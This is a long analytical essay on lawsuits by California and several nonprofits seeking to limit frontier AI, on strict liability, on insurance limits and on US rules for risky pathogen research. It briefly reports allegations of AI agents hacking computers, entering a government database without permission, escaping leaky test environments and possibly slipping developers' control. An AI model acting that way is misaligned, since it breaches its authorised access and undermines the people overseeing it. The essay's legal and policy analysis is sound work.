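Four days before California sued, four nonprofits had sought much more in a San Francisco lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to bar all five companies from building or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of the complaint. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a second proposed order, which would stop the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

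The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, because a practice that violates another law counts as unlawful under this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

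- building AI that makes repeated improvements to itself
- creating AI that equals people at most mental work (artificial general intelligence) or far surpasses them (superintelligence)
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to control

The hacking allegation is probably the easiest to fit into existing law, since breaking into computers is already illegal, though it is arguable whether a company commits the offence when its software acts against instructions. No general American statute forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits must challenge it under public nuisance, a doctrine broad enough to cover a danger that no legislature has addressed. They argue that the companies' conduct endangers public health and interferes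 with the use of property such as computer systems.

The collider plaintiffs struggled because the physicists who built the machines insisted they were safe. In this case, the defendants have supplied much of the plaintiffs' evidence. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Courts usually allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so the plaintiffs do not need a neutral expert just to show that the industry takes the danger seriously.

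These statements will help the plaintiffs but will not be enough to prove their case. Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole, which depends on governments, criminals and rival companies, and not about Anthropic's next model. The complaint also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, which sounds at least partly like a joke. If such remarks help plaintiffs win a case, lawyers will tell executives to stop making them, and the public will hear less about AI's risks from the people who know most about them.

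The companies had filed no response by 13 November, and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters.

### How the companies may defend themselves

The obvious defence is that a catastrophe is speculative, an argument that helped defeat the plaintiffs in the collider case. The new plaintiffs all try to avoid it by starting with incidents that have already happened. For example, an AI agent's entry into a government database without permission is wrong even if no later agent causes a catastrophe.

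But the incidents support some orders much better than others. A judge who finds that OpenAI's test environments leak can order OpenAI to fix them, have them inspected, or stop certain tests until it has. To freeze all five developers at their present level, the judge would have to accept that better containment cannot work and that more capable models are dangerous in themselves. The past incidents are some evidence of this, but the argument depends mostly on a forecast, so the nonprofits have not really answered the objection. California has come closer, because the remedy it seeks is closer to what allegedly went wrong.

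The states can establish standing fairly easily because they sue on behalf of the public. It is harder for the nonprofits, because no one alleges that an AI agent hacked Public Citizen, for example. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI.

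This argument would probably fail in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar one from medical groups that opposed an abortion drug, holding that an organisation cannot gain standing just by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. California's rule is easier to meet. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), its supreme court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit did not count, so the nonprofits will have to show that their staff spent time on other work to counter the conduct they are suing over. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in a different way from the rest of the public, but the nonprofits may avoid that rule by treating the nuisance as an unlawful business practice.

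The companies may also invoke freedom of speech. OpenAI is already litigating this issue in federal court, where victims' families have sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's response that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit. In 2025 another federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

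Florida has made itself more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than it needed to, because a ban on first-person language directly controls the text ChatGPT produces for people. A ban on training a model until someone has checked its containment would regulate conduct, and it would apply equally to a model that no customer ever used. The companies could reply that writing software is a form of expression, but attempts to turn this kind of argument into a general right to do research have had little success.

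Another objection is that the federal government, not a judge in Highlands County, should decide how fast the country develops AI. Trump wants to stay ahead of China and has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. On 29 September the White House reached an accord on superintelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, under which the companies are asked to commission outside safety checks but face no penalties. The plaintiffs have responded by relying entirely on state law. That kept Florida's case in a state court, but it does not answer the objection, because a state court must still follow federal law. However, the companies have little federal law to rely on. A voluntary accord cannot override a state's law as an act of Congress can, and Congress had not regulated the technology. The companies could also argue that the Constitution prevents one state from controlling business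 in all the others. That argument is stronger in Florida than in California, where several of the defendants have their headquarters.

Judges may find it easiest to hold that the question belongs to legislatures. The Oklahoma Supreme Court did something like this in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It refused to extend public nuisance law to a social problem that the other branches of government were better placed to handle. California's courts have been more willing to use the doctrine, and in 2017 they upheld an order for paint companies to pay for removing lead paint from houses. But even in California, judges can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy.

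The companies can add that California's legislature has already considered the matter. In 2025 it passed a law on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which requires disclosures from developers but does not forbid anyone to build more capable systems. However, under a 1999 California precedent, a statute blocks an unfair-competition suit only if it forbids the suit or clearly permits the conduct. A law that requires a company to report on its safety practices does not clearly permit it to lose control of its AI agents. The law is a better defence against the proposed freeze, because the legislature could have imposed a freeze and did not.

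### Strict liability and McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance

A court that won't stop research in advance can still make researchers pay for any damage their work causes. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), one of the legal teams behind the nonprofits' suit, had earlier tried to preserve the possibility of such liability for pathogen research.

A person injured in an accident must normally prove that somebody was careless. Abnormally dangerous activities are an exception. Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable, which means they must pay for the harm it causes however careful they were. Strict liability therefore affects whether people take up the activity at all. A careful laboratory that is liable only for carelessness has no financial reason to ask whether an experiment is worth its remaining risk. Under strict liability it does, because it must pay for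 any harm the experiment causes.

To decide which activities qualify, many courts use the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made law. It lists six factors, which judges weigh together:

1. how great the risk is that the activity will harm somebody
2. how serious the harm is likely to be
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
4. how uncommon the activity is
5. how unsuitable the place is for it
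6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Blasting with dynamite is the textbook example of an abnormally dangerous activity. Even a careful blaster cannot fully control where the rock will fly, few people blast, and in a city the neighbours are close. Blasting qualifies even though it is useful, so an activity need not meet every factor.

In *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, people who had caught COVID-19 or lost relatives to it sued a New York nonprofit that had supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. They alleged that the virus had come from that laboratory, and their claims included strict liability. The trial court in Rockland County, New York, dismissed the whole case.

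The judge's reasoning on strict liability, as LASST quotes it, follows the Restatement fairly closely. The court found no high risk that scientific research would injure people, and no likelihood of great harm, because "laboratory accidents are rare". It considered a laboratory an appropriate place for research. It pointed out that the plaintiffs themselves said reasonable care would have prevented the release. It also called coronavirus research extremely valuable and found that no risks outweighed that value.

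The court reached these conclusions about "scientific research" as a whole, a category that includes a lot of harmless work. Almost any activity looks safe if a court judges it as part of a broad enough category. Driving is an ordinary activity, for example, but driving a tanker of nitroglycerine through a town may not be, and a judge who considered only driving in general would miss the difference. The court's view of the benefits has the same problem. It credited the search for the next dangerous virus with great value to society, but one risky experiment contributes only a small part of that value and may contribute most of the danger.

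The Restatement also treats the size of accidents as a separate factor from how often they happen. Most laboratory infections harm one person or nobody, but a rare accident with a microbe that can cause a pandemic could harm millions. The suitability of the place also makes less sense as a factor for such a microbe. Moving a blaster out of town protects the neighbours, but a pandemic would reach them from a laboratory anywhere on Earth.

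The court's reasoning about reasonable care was much stronger. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Posner refused to impose strict liability on a manufacturer after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that carelessness had probably caused the leak, so ordinary negligence law could deal with it. Plaintiffs in a case like *McKinniss* face the same problem. The more evidence they produce that a laboratory was sloppy, the easier it is for a judge to conclude that a careful laboratory would have been safe. To avoid this, they would have to show that even well-run laboratories sometimes let pathogens escape.

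When the plaintiffs appealed, LASST filed a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets an outsider advise judges on a case. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the molecular biologist Alina Chan and Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats, joined it. They argued that research on potential pandemic pathogens can cause a catastrophe, that laboratory accidents are more common than people suppose, and that the dangers of some of this research almost certainly exceed its benefits. LASST did not ask the judges to revive the suit, but it worried that later courts would read the decision as a rule that strict liability can never apply to research. It asked for an opinion that would let those courts consider each project on its facts.

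LASST's own position is fairly modest. It would apply strict liability to work with potential pandemic pathogens at "an inappropriate biosafety level", meaning in a laboratory with too little containment for the microbe. Such a laboratory would arguably be negligent already, so the proposal may change less than it appears to. Its main benefit would be that victims would not have to prove which careless act let the pathogen out, which they could rarely discover from outside the laboratory.

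The appeal was still pending when LASST described its brief. Even if the appeal revived the strict liability claim, the plaintiffs would still have to prove that research caused the pandemic, and scientists and governments disagree about whether it did. LASST takes no formal position, though it considers the laboratory theory credible. The cause of any large outbreak would be similarly hard to prove, since the evidence may be in a foreign country or inside the organisation with most to lose from it.

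A newer version of the Restatement would make such claims somewhat easier. Its test is whether an activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity's value is no longer part of the test, so a laboratory doing valuable work could still have to pay for its accidents, much as a construction company pays for damage from blasting even though its work is useful.

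### Why damages and insurance run out

Even if proof were easy and liability strict, damages would fail to deter the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with assets of $100 billion is planning a project with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the company's expected bill is $100 million, which equals the expected harm to everybody else. A company that wanted only to make money would then buy any safeguard that prevented more harm than it cost.

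Now suppose the disaster would kill a million people. If each life is worth $10 million, a little less than the figure US transport officials use, the damage is $10 trillion and the expected harm is $10 billion. The company's expected bill is still $100 million, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $50 million, so the company would lose money by buying it. Strict liability doesn't help, because the company would be bankrupt either way.

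The example is exaggerated in one respect, because executives do not want to die in a pandemic or kill anybody else. Damages for small accidents may also reduce the risk of catastrophe, since the lock that keeps a mild virus in a laboratory will also keep in a deadly one. But if the catastrophe would have different causes from the small accidents, the company learns little about it from paying for those accidents.

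Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed strengthening the deterrent with punitive damages. When an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add damages for the larger risk the company took. In the example, if one project in ten led to such a warning accident, the penalty would have to be $100 billion for the expected penalty to equal the expected harm of $10 billion. That would take everything the company owned. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so an accident that did $5 million of damage would normally produce a penalty of less than $50 million. The scheme also has no effect if the disaster comes without a warning accident.

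Another possibility is to require companies to carry insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company beforehand and to charge more for risky projects, so safer companies would save money even if no accident ever happened. But an insurer can go bankrupt too. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told investors in November 2026, shortly before selling shares to the public, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. This is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to mention every danger they can think of, but it is better evidence that nobody should count on insurance to cover one. American property insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay out, about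 a tenth of the loss in the example.

Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires each reactor's owner to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the owners contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund would together provide about $16 billion. The owners are not liable for damage beyond that amount, and Congress would have to decide what to do about it. The Act made nuclear power insurable largely by limiting what victims could claim, which reduced the industry's financial incentive to prevent the very worst accidents. But Congress also required every operator to get a licence before starting a reactor.

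## Review boards for pathogen research

A pathogen experiment worth funding is usually new, unlike the reactors that nuclear regulators license, which engineers have built hundreds of times. The closest equivalent of a licence is therefore approval from a panel of experts who have read the proposal. The panel meets before the work starts, when little is lost by stopping it, and its members can follow the science better than a judge can. They can also ask for changes that remove much of the danger and keep most of the benefit.

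A panel can only judge the proposals it receives. Federal agencies fund thousands of biology projects a year, nearly all harmless, and somebody has to pick out the few that need further review. If the researcher or the funder does this, the panel depends on the people whose judgement it should be checking. American officials and scientists have been working on this problem since 2011 and have taken advance review further for pathogens than for AI or nanotechnology.

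### The bird flu papers

NIH funded both the Dutch and Wisconsin laboratories that made H5N1 bird flu more contagious. Their institutions had checked that the virus would be contained, and the NIH Guidelines also dealt mainly with containment. No rule required anyone to assess whether the experiments were worth doing. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised the government on dual-use research (research whose results people could use for good or for harm), first saw the work in late 2011, as two finished papers.

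By then the altered viruses existed, and the only remaining decision was what to publish. In December 2011 the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The journals were willing to wait if the US government could get the full version to scientists who needed it, but officials never found a workable way to do this. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and recommended publishing both, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Dutch one. Both appeared in full that year. The Dutch government had treated its scientists' manuscript as a sensitive export and required them to get a licence before sending it to the journal.

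Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped this kind of work voluntarily, announcing a 60-day halt in January 2012 that lasted a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the government released two sets of rules in February 2013, a month after the halt ended. One set limited the H5N1 experiments that the US health department would fund. For example, the virus had to be one that could plausibly arise in nature, and there had to be no safer way to answer the question. This was the first American rule under which the government considered, before awarding a grant, whether an experiment of this kind should happen at all, but it covered only one type of virus.

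The other set was a draft of wider rules on dual-use research, which required universities to screen their own projects. The final version came out in September 2014. It applied to work with any of 15 dangerous pathogens, including H5N1 and Ebola, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, but the list included no coronaviruses.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

In the summer of 2014, U.S. government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to live anthrax. That October, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected about twenty projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them. It gave officials time to think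 but did not give them a method for deciding which projects should go ahead.

In December 2017, the health department issued a review framework and NIH lifted the pause. Under the framework, a committee of officials would examine any proposal expected to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning roughly a microbe that someone had made more dangerous and that was likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent. The committee would advise the funder, which would make the decision. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of their article, Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz found the framework's principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

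The committee saw only the projects that the funding institutes sent it, and in its first four years they sent three. NIH's infectious disease institute, for instance, decided by itself that EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus work in Wuhan fell outside the framework, reasoning that nobody had shown that the bat viruses involved could infect people. The institute may have read the definition fairly, but no outsider considered the question.

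The definition of which pathogens needed review was also too narrow. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but because it kills only a small share of those it infects, a virus like it might not have counted as virulent enough to need review. In 2022 the government's biosecurity advisers proposed dropping the emphasis on high fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, thought the proposals made important advances but left many things unaddressed.

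A dispute in Boston that October exposed another gap. Boston University scientists had made a hybrid of two variants of the COVID-19 virus, and NIH asked why nobody had consulted it. The university replied that the rules did not apply because federal money had not paid for the experiment. *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that critics also complained of officials' secrecy about how they made decisions. The city's public health commission had approved the work. It regulates such laboratories whoever funds them, so Boston, like Cambridge in the 1970s, had broader authority over the research than the federal government did.

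### The 2024 policy and the order that displaced it

In May 2024 the White House announced a single policy on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens for every federal agency that funded such work. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy would send more studies to special review than the old rules had, but fewer than a proposal from the previous year would have. Researchers and their universities would screen proposals first, and the most worrying ones would go up to the funder's parent department.

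The policy pleased people who usually disagreed. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the earlier guidance. His main complaint was that the public would still learn little about the risky projects officials evaluated. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its success would depend on how health officials interpreted it. University staff who had to apply it were less happy because they found much of its wording vague.

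This disagreement was never settled, because on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to replace it. The order described existing oversight as insufficient. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and called for new rules within 120 days, with independent review, audits and real penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already drawn up procedures for the abandoned policy. Four days after the order, NIH was the only agency that had told them what to do instead.

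Several experts told *Science* that the order was so broad it might stop useful, low-risk studies, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

Most earlier rules started from a list of microbes. The policy dated 20 July 2026 starts from what an experiment might cause. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this change as a move to a risk-based approach. The case for it is strong, since no list drawn up before 2020 could have named the virus that caused COVID-19. But scientists can check a list quickly, while predicting consequences takes judgement, and competent people may disagree.

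The U.S. Government text names seven outcomes. An experiment meets the first half of the definition of DGOF research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of them:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening useful immunity to it, or a vaccine against it
3. making it resist drugs or other treatments used in medicine or farming, or making it harder to detect
4. making it hardier, more contagious or easier to spread
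5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The second half is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Without this condition, the policy would prohibit some useful medicine. Doctors already treat melanoma with a herpes virus that scientists altered to attack tumours, which changed the tissues it infects. But the condition is fairly easy to meet. The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Research on a crop disease that killed nobody could therefore qualify, although the disease would be far from a catastrophic risk.

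Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research. They may fund "potential" DGOF research, which could lead to one of the same outcomes, if a review board first confirms that it is not prohibited. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It therefore prohibits research with a substantial risk of these outcomes, requires review when the risk is non-trivial, and does neither when the risk is very small, but it attaches no numbers to these terms. A scientist who thinks an experiment has a one in twenty chance of producing a vaccine-resistant virus can't tell from the text whether the government will ban the experiment or review it.

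It is also unclear whether a large enough benefit can make a project permissible. The table of rules prohibits DGOF research, but a footnote says that some research will help to develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. If this weighing can take an experiment out of the prohibited category, the ban is less absolute than the government has said; otherwise, the footnote has little effect. This may be the most important question for the review board to settle, because the hardest cases are experiments that are both dangerous and useful.

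### One proposal's route through review

Suppose a university virologist wants NIH money to find out how long an existing poultry vaccine will keep working against bird flu. She plans to study viruses taken from sick birds. NIH could not fund her if she planned to make a virus that defeats the vaccine and its spread could do serious damage. But viruses change as they multiply, and one that resists the vaccine might arise without her trying to make it.

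Before she applies, she must state in writing whether the project is DGOF research or potential DGOF research, and she decides it is the latter. Her university must have a review committee of at least five members who know enough life science to judge such work and have no stake in it. She and the committee write a first comparison of the risks and benefits, and a designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.

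NIH then considers the proposal alongside the others it has received. The virologist and the committee must supply a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan only if NIH is thinking of funding the work. The plan might commit her to stop as soon as tests show the vaccine failing. Under the policy, the plan must prevent DGOF research from happening, so a plan to do it safely in a better laboratory would not qualify.

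The file then goes to the independent third-party review body, a single board for the whole government. Its members are to include microbiologists, doctors, ethicists, and security and law enforcement specialists. Intelligence and defence agencies can share information with the board. It should answer within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 if officials request an expedited review because the project responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. A 90-day wait is tolerable for a grant that may take most of a year to arrange, but it would be a long time during an outbreak that nobody had yet declared an emergency.

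The board advises NIH, which makes the decision. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer be able to assess their own work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. His claim is only partly true, because the funding agencies set up the board, government officials sit on it, and an agency can apparently reject its advice. Still, the board must publish its members' names and report every year on its recommendations, with exceptions for sensitive information. An agency that ignored the board would probably have to explain itself, which was seldom necessary under the 2017 framework.

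If NIH funds the project, the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following her plan. A vaccine-resistant virus that appears unexpectedly is not a violation as long as she recognises it, stops the work and reports it.

Suppose she had thought resistance too unlikely to mention and had attested that her project belonged in neither category. NIH is supposed to catch such mistakes when it reads the proposal. If it misses hers, the board may still find it through random audits, which can cover up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. Her attestation would have at least a three-in-four chance of escaping an audit that year, and the board could audit none because the policy sets no minimum.

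The penalties partly make up for the limited auditing. Losing federal life sciences money for up to five years would end many academic careers, and a researcher's university could face the same penalties. Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, wording that refers to the False Claims Act. Under that Act, a person or institution that knowingly deceives the government to get money can owe three times the loss. A whistleblower, such as a disgruntled colleague, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which may be a bigger threat to a dishonest researcher than an audit.

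Severe penalties deter lying, but they do much less to prevent honest misjudgement. The Australian scientists who created the lethal mousepox virus would probably have signed a negative attestation in good faith. An honest researcher who fears the penalties also has reason to declare almost everything, and a board that receives hundreds of harmless proposals will have less time for the dangerous ones.

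### Whether the new system has started

The policy sets two different deadlines for the detailed guidance that universities need. Its opening section gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days, which expired on 17 November 2026. This is presumably why CIDRAP reported that the rules would take effect in mid-November. The NIH notice of 28 July also promised guidance within 120 days. The review board was due within 90 days, by 18 October, or by 26 October if counted from the policy's public release.

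In early December 2026 there was no public sign of NIH's guidance or of the board's membership. Projects that NIH has already flagged will stay on hold until both are in place, so for the scientists running them, a temporary suspension has worked much like a ban.

### Mirror organisms and computer designs

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror organism would be a microbe built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and it is probably at least a decade away. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in *Science* that such a microbe might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could eat it, so it could spread with little to stop it.

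The July policy classes the creation of mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, so federal agencies may not fund it. 虎嗅网 reports that no government had yet banned such work by law, and that some scientists think any ban would be premature. The case for acting early is stronger here than for most research, because stopping now would sacrifice little when no patient is waiting for a mirror microbe and no industry depends on one.

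The danger of mirror life closely resembles that of grey goo, since both involve a hypothetical replicator with no natural enemies. Governments waited for nanotechnology products before acting, but one government has already withdrawn its funding for mirror life, before the organism exists, and scientists in the field asked for limits. The funding policy mentions only the creation of mirror organisms. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The policy doesn't define when work on the parts becomes work on the organism. Reynolds raised the same problem of definition about a ban on assemblers.

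The policy is much less strict about computer work. It does not prohibit federally funded scientists from using software to design a new form of pathogen unless a foreign entity on the government's list of concern is involved. Review begins when a proposal includes plans to make the pathogen. A White House group will monitor developments in biology and AI, but Nextgov notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

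Drawing the line here makes sense for preventing accidents, because a computer file can't infect anyone, but it is harder to defend as a safeguard against misuse. The policy itself recognises that information can be hazardous, and the design might be enough for someone who wanted a weapon. The next chance to stop such a person comes when they order the DNA. In June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including Altman and Amodei, asked lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records, which would cover buyers who never apply for a grant.

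### Too strict and too lax

The government argues that some experiments are not worth their risks under any precautions, and that the public should not pay for them. VOA quotes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, as saying that the government's duty was to protect Americans and "not fund research that could put them at risk". Bhattacharya was more measured, saying in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits, and that the framework is for work that could create extraordinary biological risks.

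Lipsitch shares the policy's aim and has asked for stricter control for more than a decade, but he told *Science*, in remarks reproduced by SEJ, that the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". This criticism is serious because officials could read "substantial risk" narrowly and approve nearly everything, and their successors could read it broadly and stop nearly everything. Researchers plan years ahead, so they need to know which reading will apply.

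Gronvall has a more fundamental objection, that the policy was "intended to put a chill" on all infectious disease research. She also argues, in 虎嗅网, that researchers often do an experiment because they can't predict its result. She is right, but this also means a scientist can't promise that the result will be safe. That supports stopping rules during an experiment, which the policy includes, more than it supports leaving the choice to the scientist.

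The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports "a robust oversight process" but considers the line between the prohibited and potential categories "ambiguous as written". It also objects to combining broad definitions with high penalties. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. This investment would reduce accidental escapes but would not stop people from misusing published results.

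The projects that NIH paused in 2025 suggest that the fear of overreach is reasonable. 虎嗅网 reports 40 such projects and says that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable with antibiotics. Others study antibodies without using a pathogen directly. NIH flagged these projects under the 2025 order, before the new definitions existed, so a working board might release many of them. A critic quoted in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table". The three referrals in four years are a good answer to the first question, but the second can't be answered until officials name the members.

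### Laboratories that take no federal money

A company that receives no federal funds does not have to submit its pathogen research to the new board. It could lawfully carry out an experiment that would lose a university its grants. Trump's 2025 order gave officials 180 days, until November 2025, to produce a strategy on research without federal funding. Under the July 2026 policy, a working group will explore further regulation or legislation. For now, the policy strongly encourages companies without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal funding or contracts later.

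The main federal law covering private laboratories established the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress started the program in 1996, after a man with extremist connections ordered plague bacteria by mail, and greatly strengthened it after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of roughly sixty dangerous microbes and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and the deadlier bird flu viruses. Anyone who wants to possess one must register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks everyone with access. Possessing a listed agent without registering is punishable by up to five years in prison.

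These powers are much stronger than a funder's, but they mostly control who has a pathogen and how they guard it. The programme requires advance approval for only a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to treat it. A registered company with good security could do a lot of alarming research without anyone asking whether the benefits justified it. The programme also covers only what is on its list, which has never included the ordinary virus that causes COVID-19. The U.S. Government policy does not change these regulations.

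Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring anyone who plans DGOF research to get a licence, whoever funds it. The Select Agent Program shows that inspectors can supervise private laboratories. But a criminal law needs more precise language than a grant condition. In the fetal research cases, judges struck down laws that left scientists guessing about what was prohibited, and a law that used the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" would be easy to challenge for the same reason.

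### Senator Paul's Security Board

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, want to take decisions about funding high-risk biology away from the funders. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to review federal funding for this research. According to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*, the board could permit a project, pause it or require changes, and its decisions would be binding. NIH could therefore not fund a project that the board had refused. BillTrack50 reports that researchers and agencies that disobeyed could lose funding, and that federal employees could face discipline. The bill authorises $30 million a year for the board from 2026 to 2035 and provides for regular audits by Congress's auditors.

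The same senators introduced an earlier version in 2024, with rules meant to keep the board independent. The board would have been a separate agency with nine members, most of them scientists from outside government. Nobody who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could join. Anyone who had taken part in federally funded high-risk research in that period could not be director, and other members had to disclose any such work. The President could remove a member only for a reason such as neglect of duty, though the Supreme Court has in recent years narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way.

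Independence of this kind would deal with the conflict of interest much better than the July policy does, but it would create a new bias. Board members would be blamed if an experiment they approved caused an outbreak, but nobody would find out if one they refused would have led to a vaccine. They would therefore have good reason to refuse too often, just as a funder that wants results has reason to approve too often. The 2024 version made this worse by treating even the collection of samples of a potential pandemic virus as high-risk research, which might have slowed the tracking of an outbreak.

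The Senate's homeland security committee, which Paul chairs, approved the current bill by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025. Herrin reports in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* that the two opponents were Democrats and that Morgan Griffith of Virginia had introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar that September. Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* still listed this as the last action in June 2026, and there has been no sign of a vote since. The 2024 version also got through committee but expired with that Congress. This one will expire too unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if they did, the board would control only federal money, so a privately funded laboratory would not need its permission.

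## Government review of AI models before training or release

The leading AI developers have no federal research grants to lose, so a government generally has to pass a law to have a say before they train or release a model.

Drug regulation is the usual precedent. A US company must send the Food and Drug Administration its plans at least 30 days before it first tests a new drug on people, and it needs the agency's approval before selling the drug. Supporters of similar rules for frontier AI point out that some releases are irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and no later order can recall the copies. A rule that binds every developer would also let cautious companies wait without falling behind careless ones, but voluntary frameworks have failed to make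 that possible.

The proposals range from paperwork to prohibition:

| Form of control | Who decides whether to go ahead | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | The developer | A fine for a missing plan, and under some laws for a broken one |
| Reporting incidents | The developer | A fine for staying silent |
| Outside testing | Usually the developer, after seeing the results | Bad publicity, or a fine for refusing the test |
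| Licence before release | An agency | The model stays inside the company |
| Licence before training | An agency | The training run does not start |
| Ban on some goals, such as superintelligence | The legislature | The work is illegal, however careful the developer |

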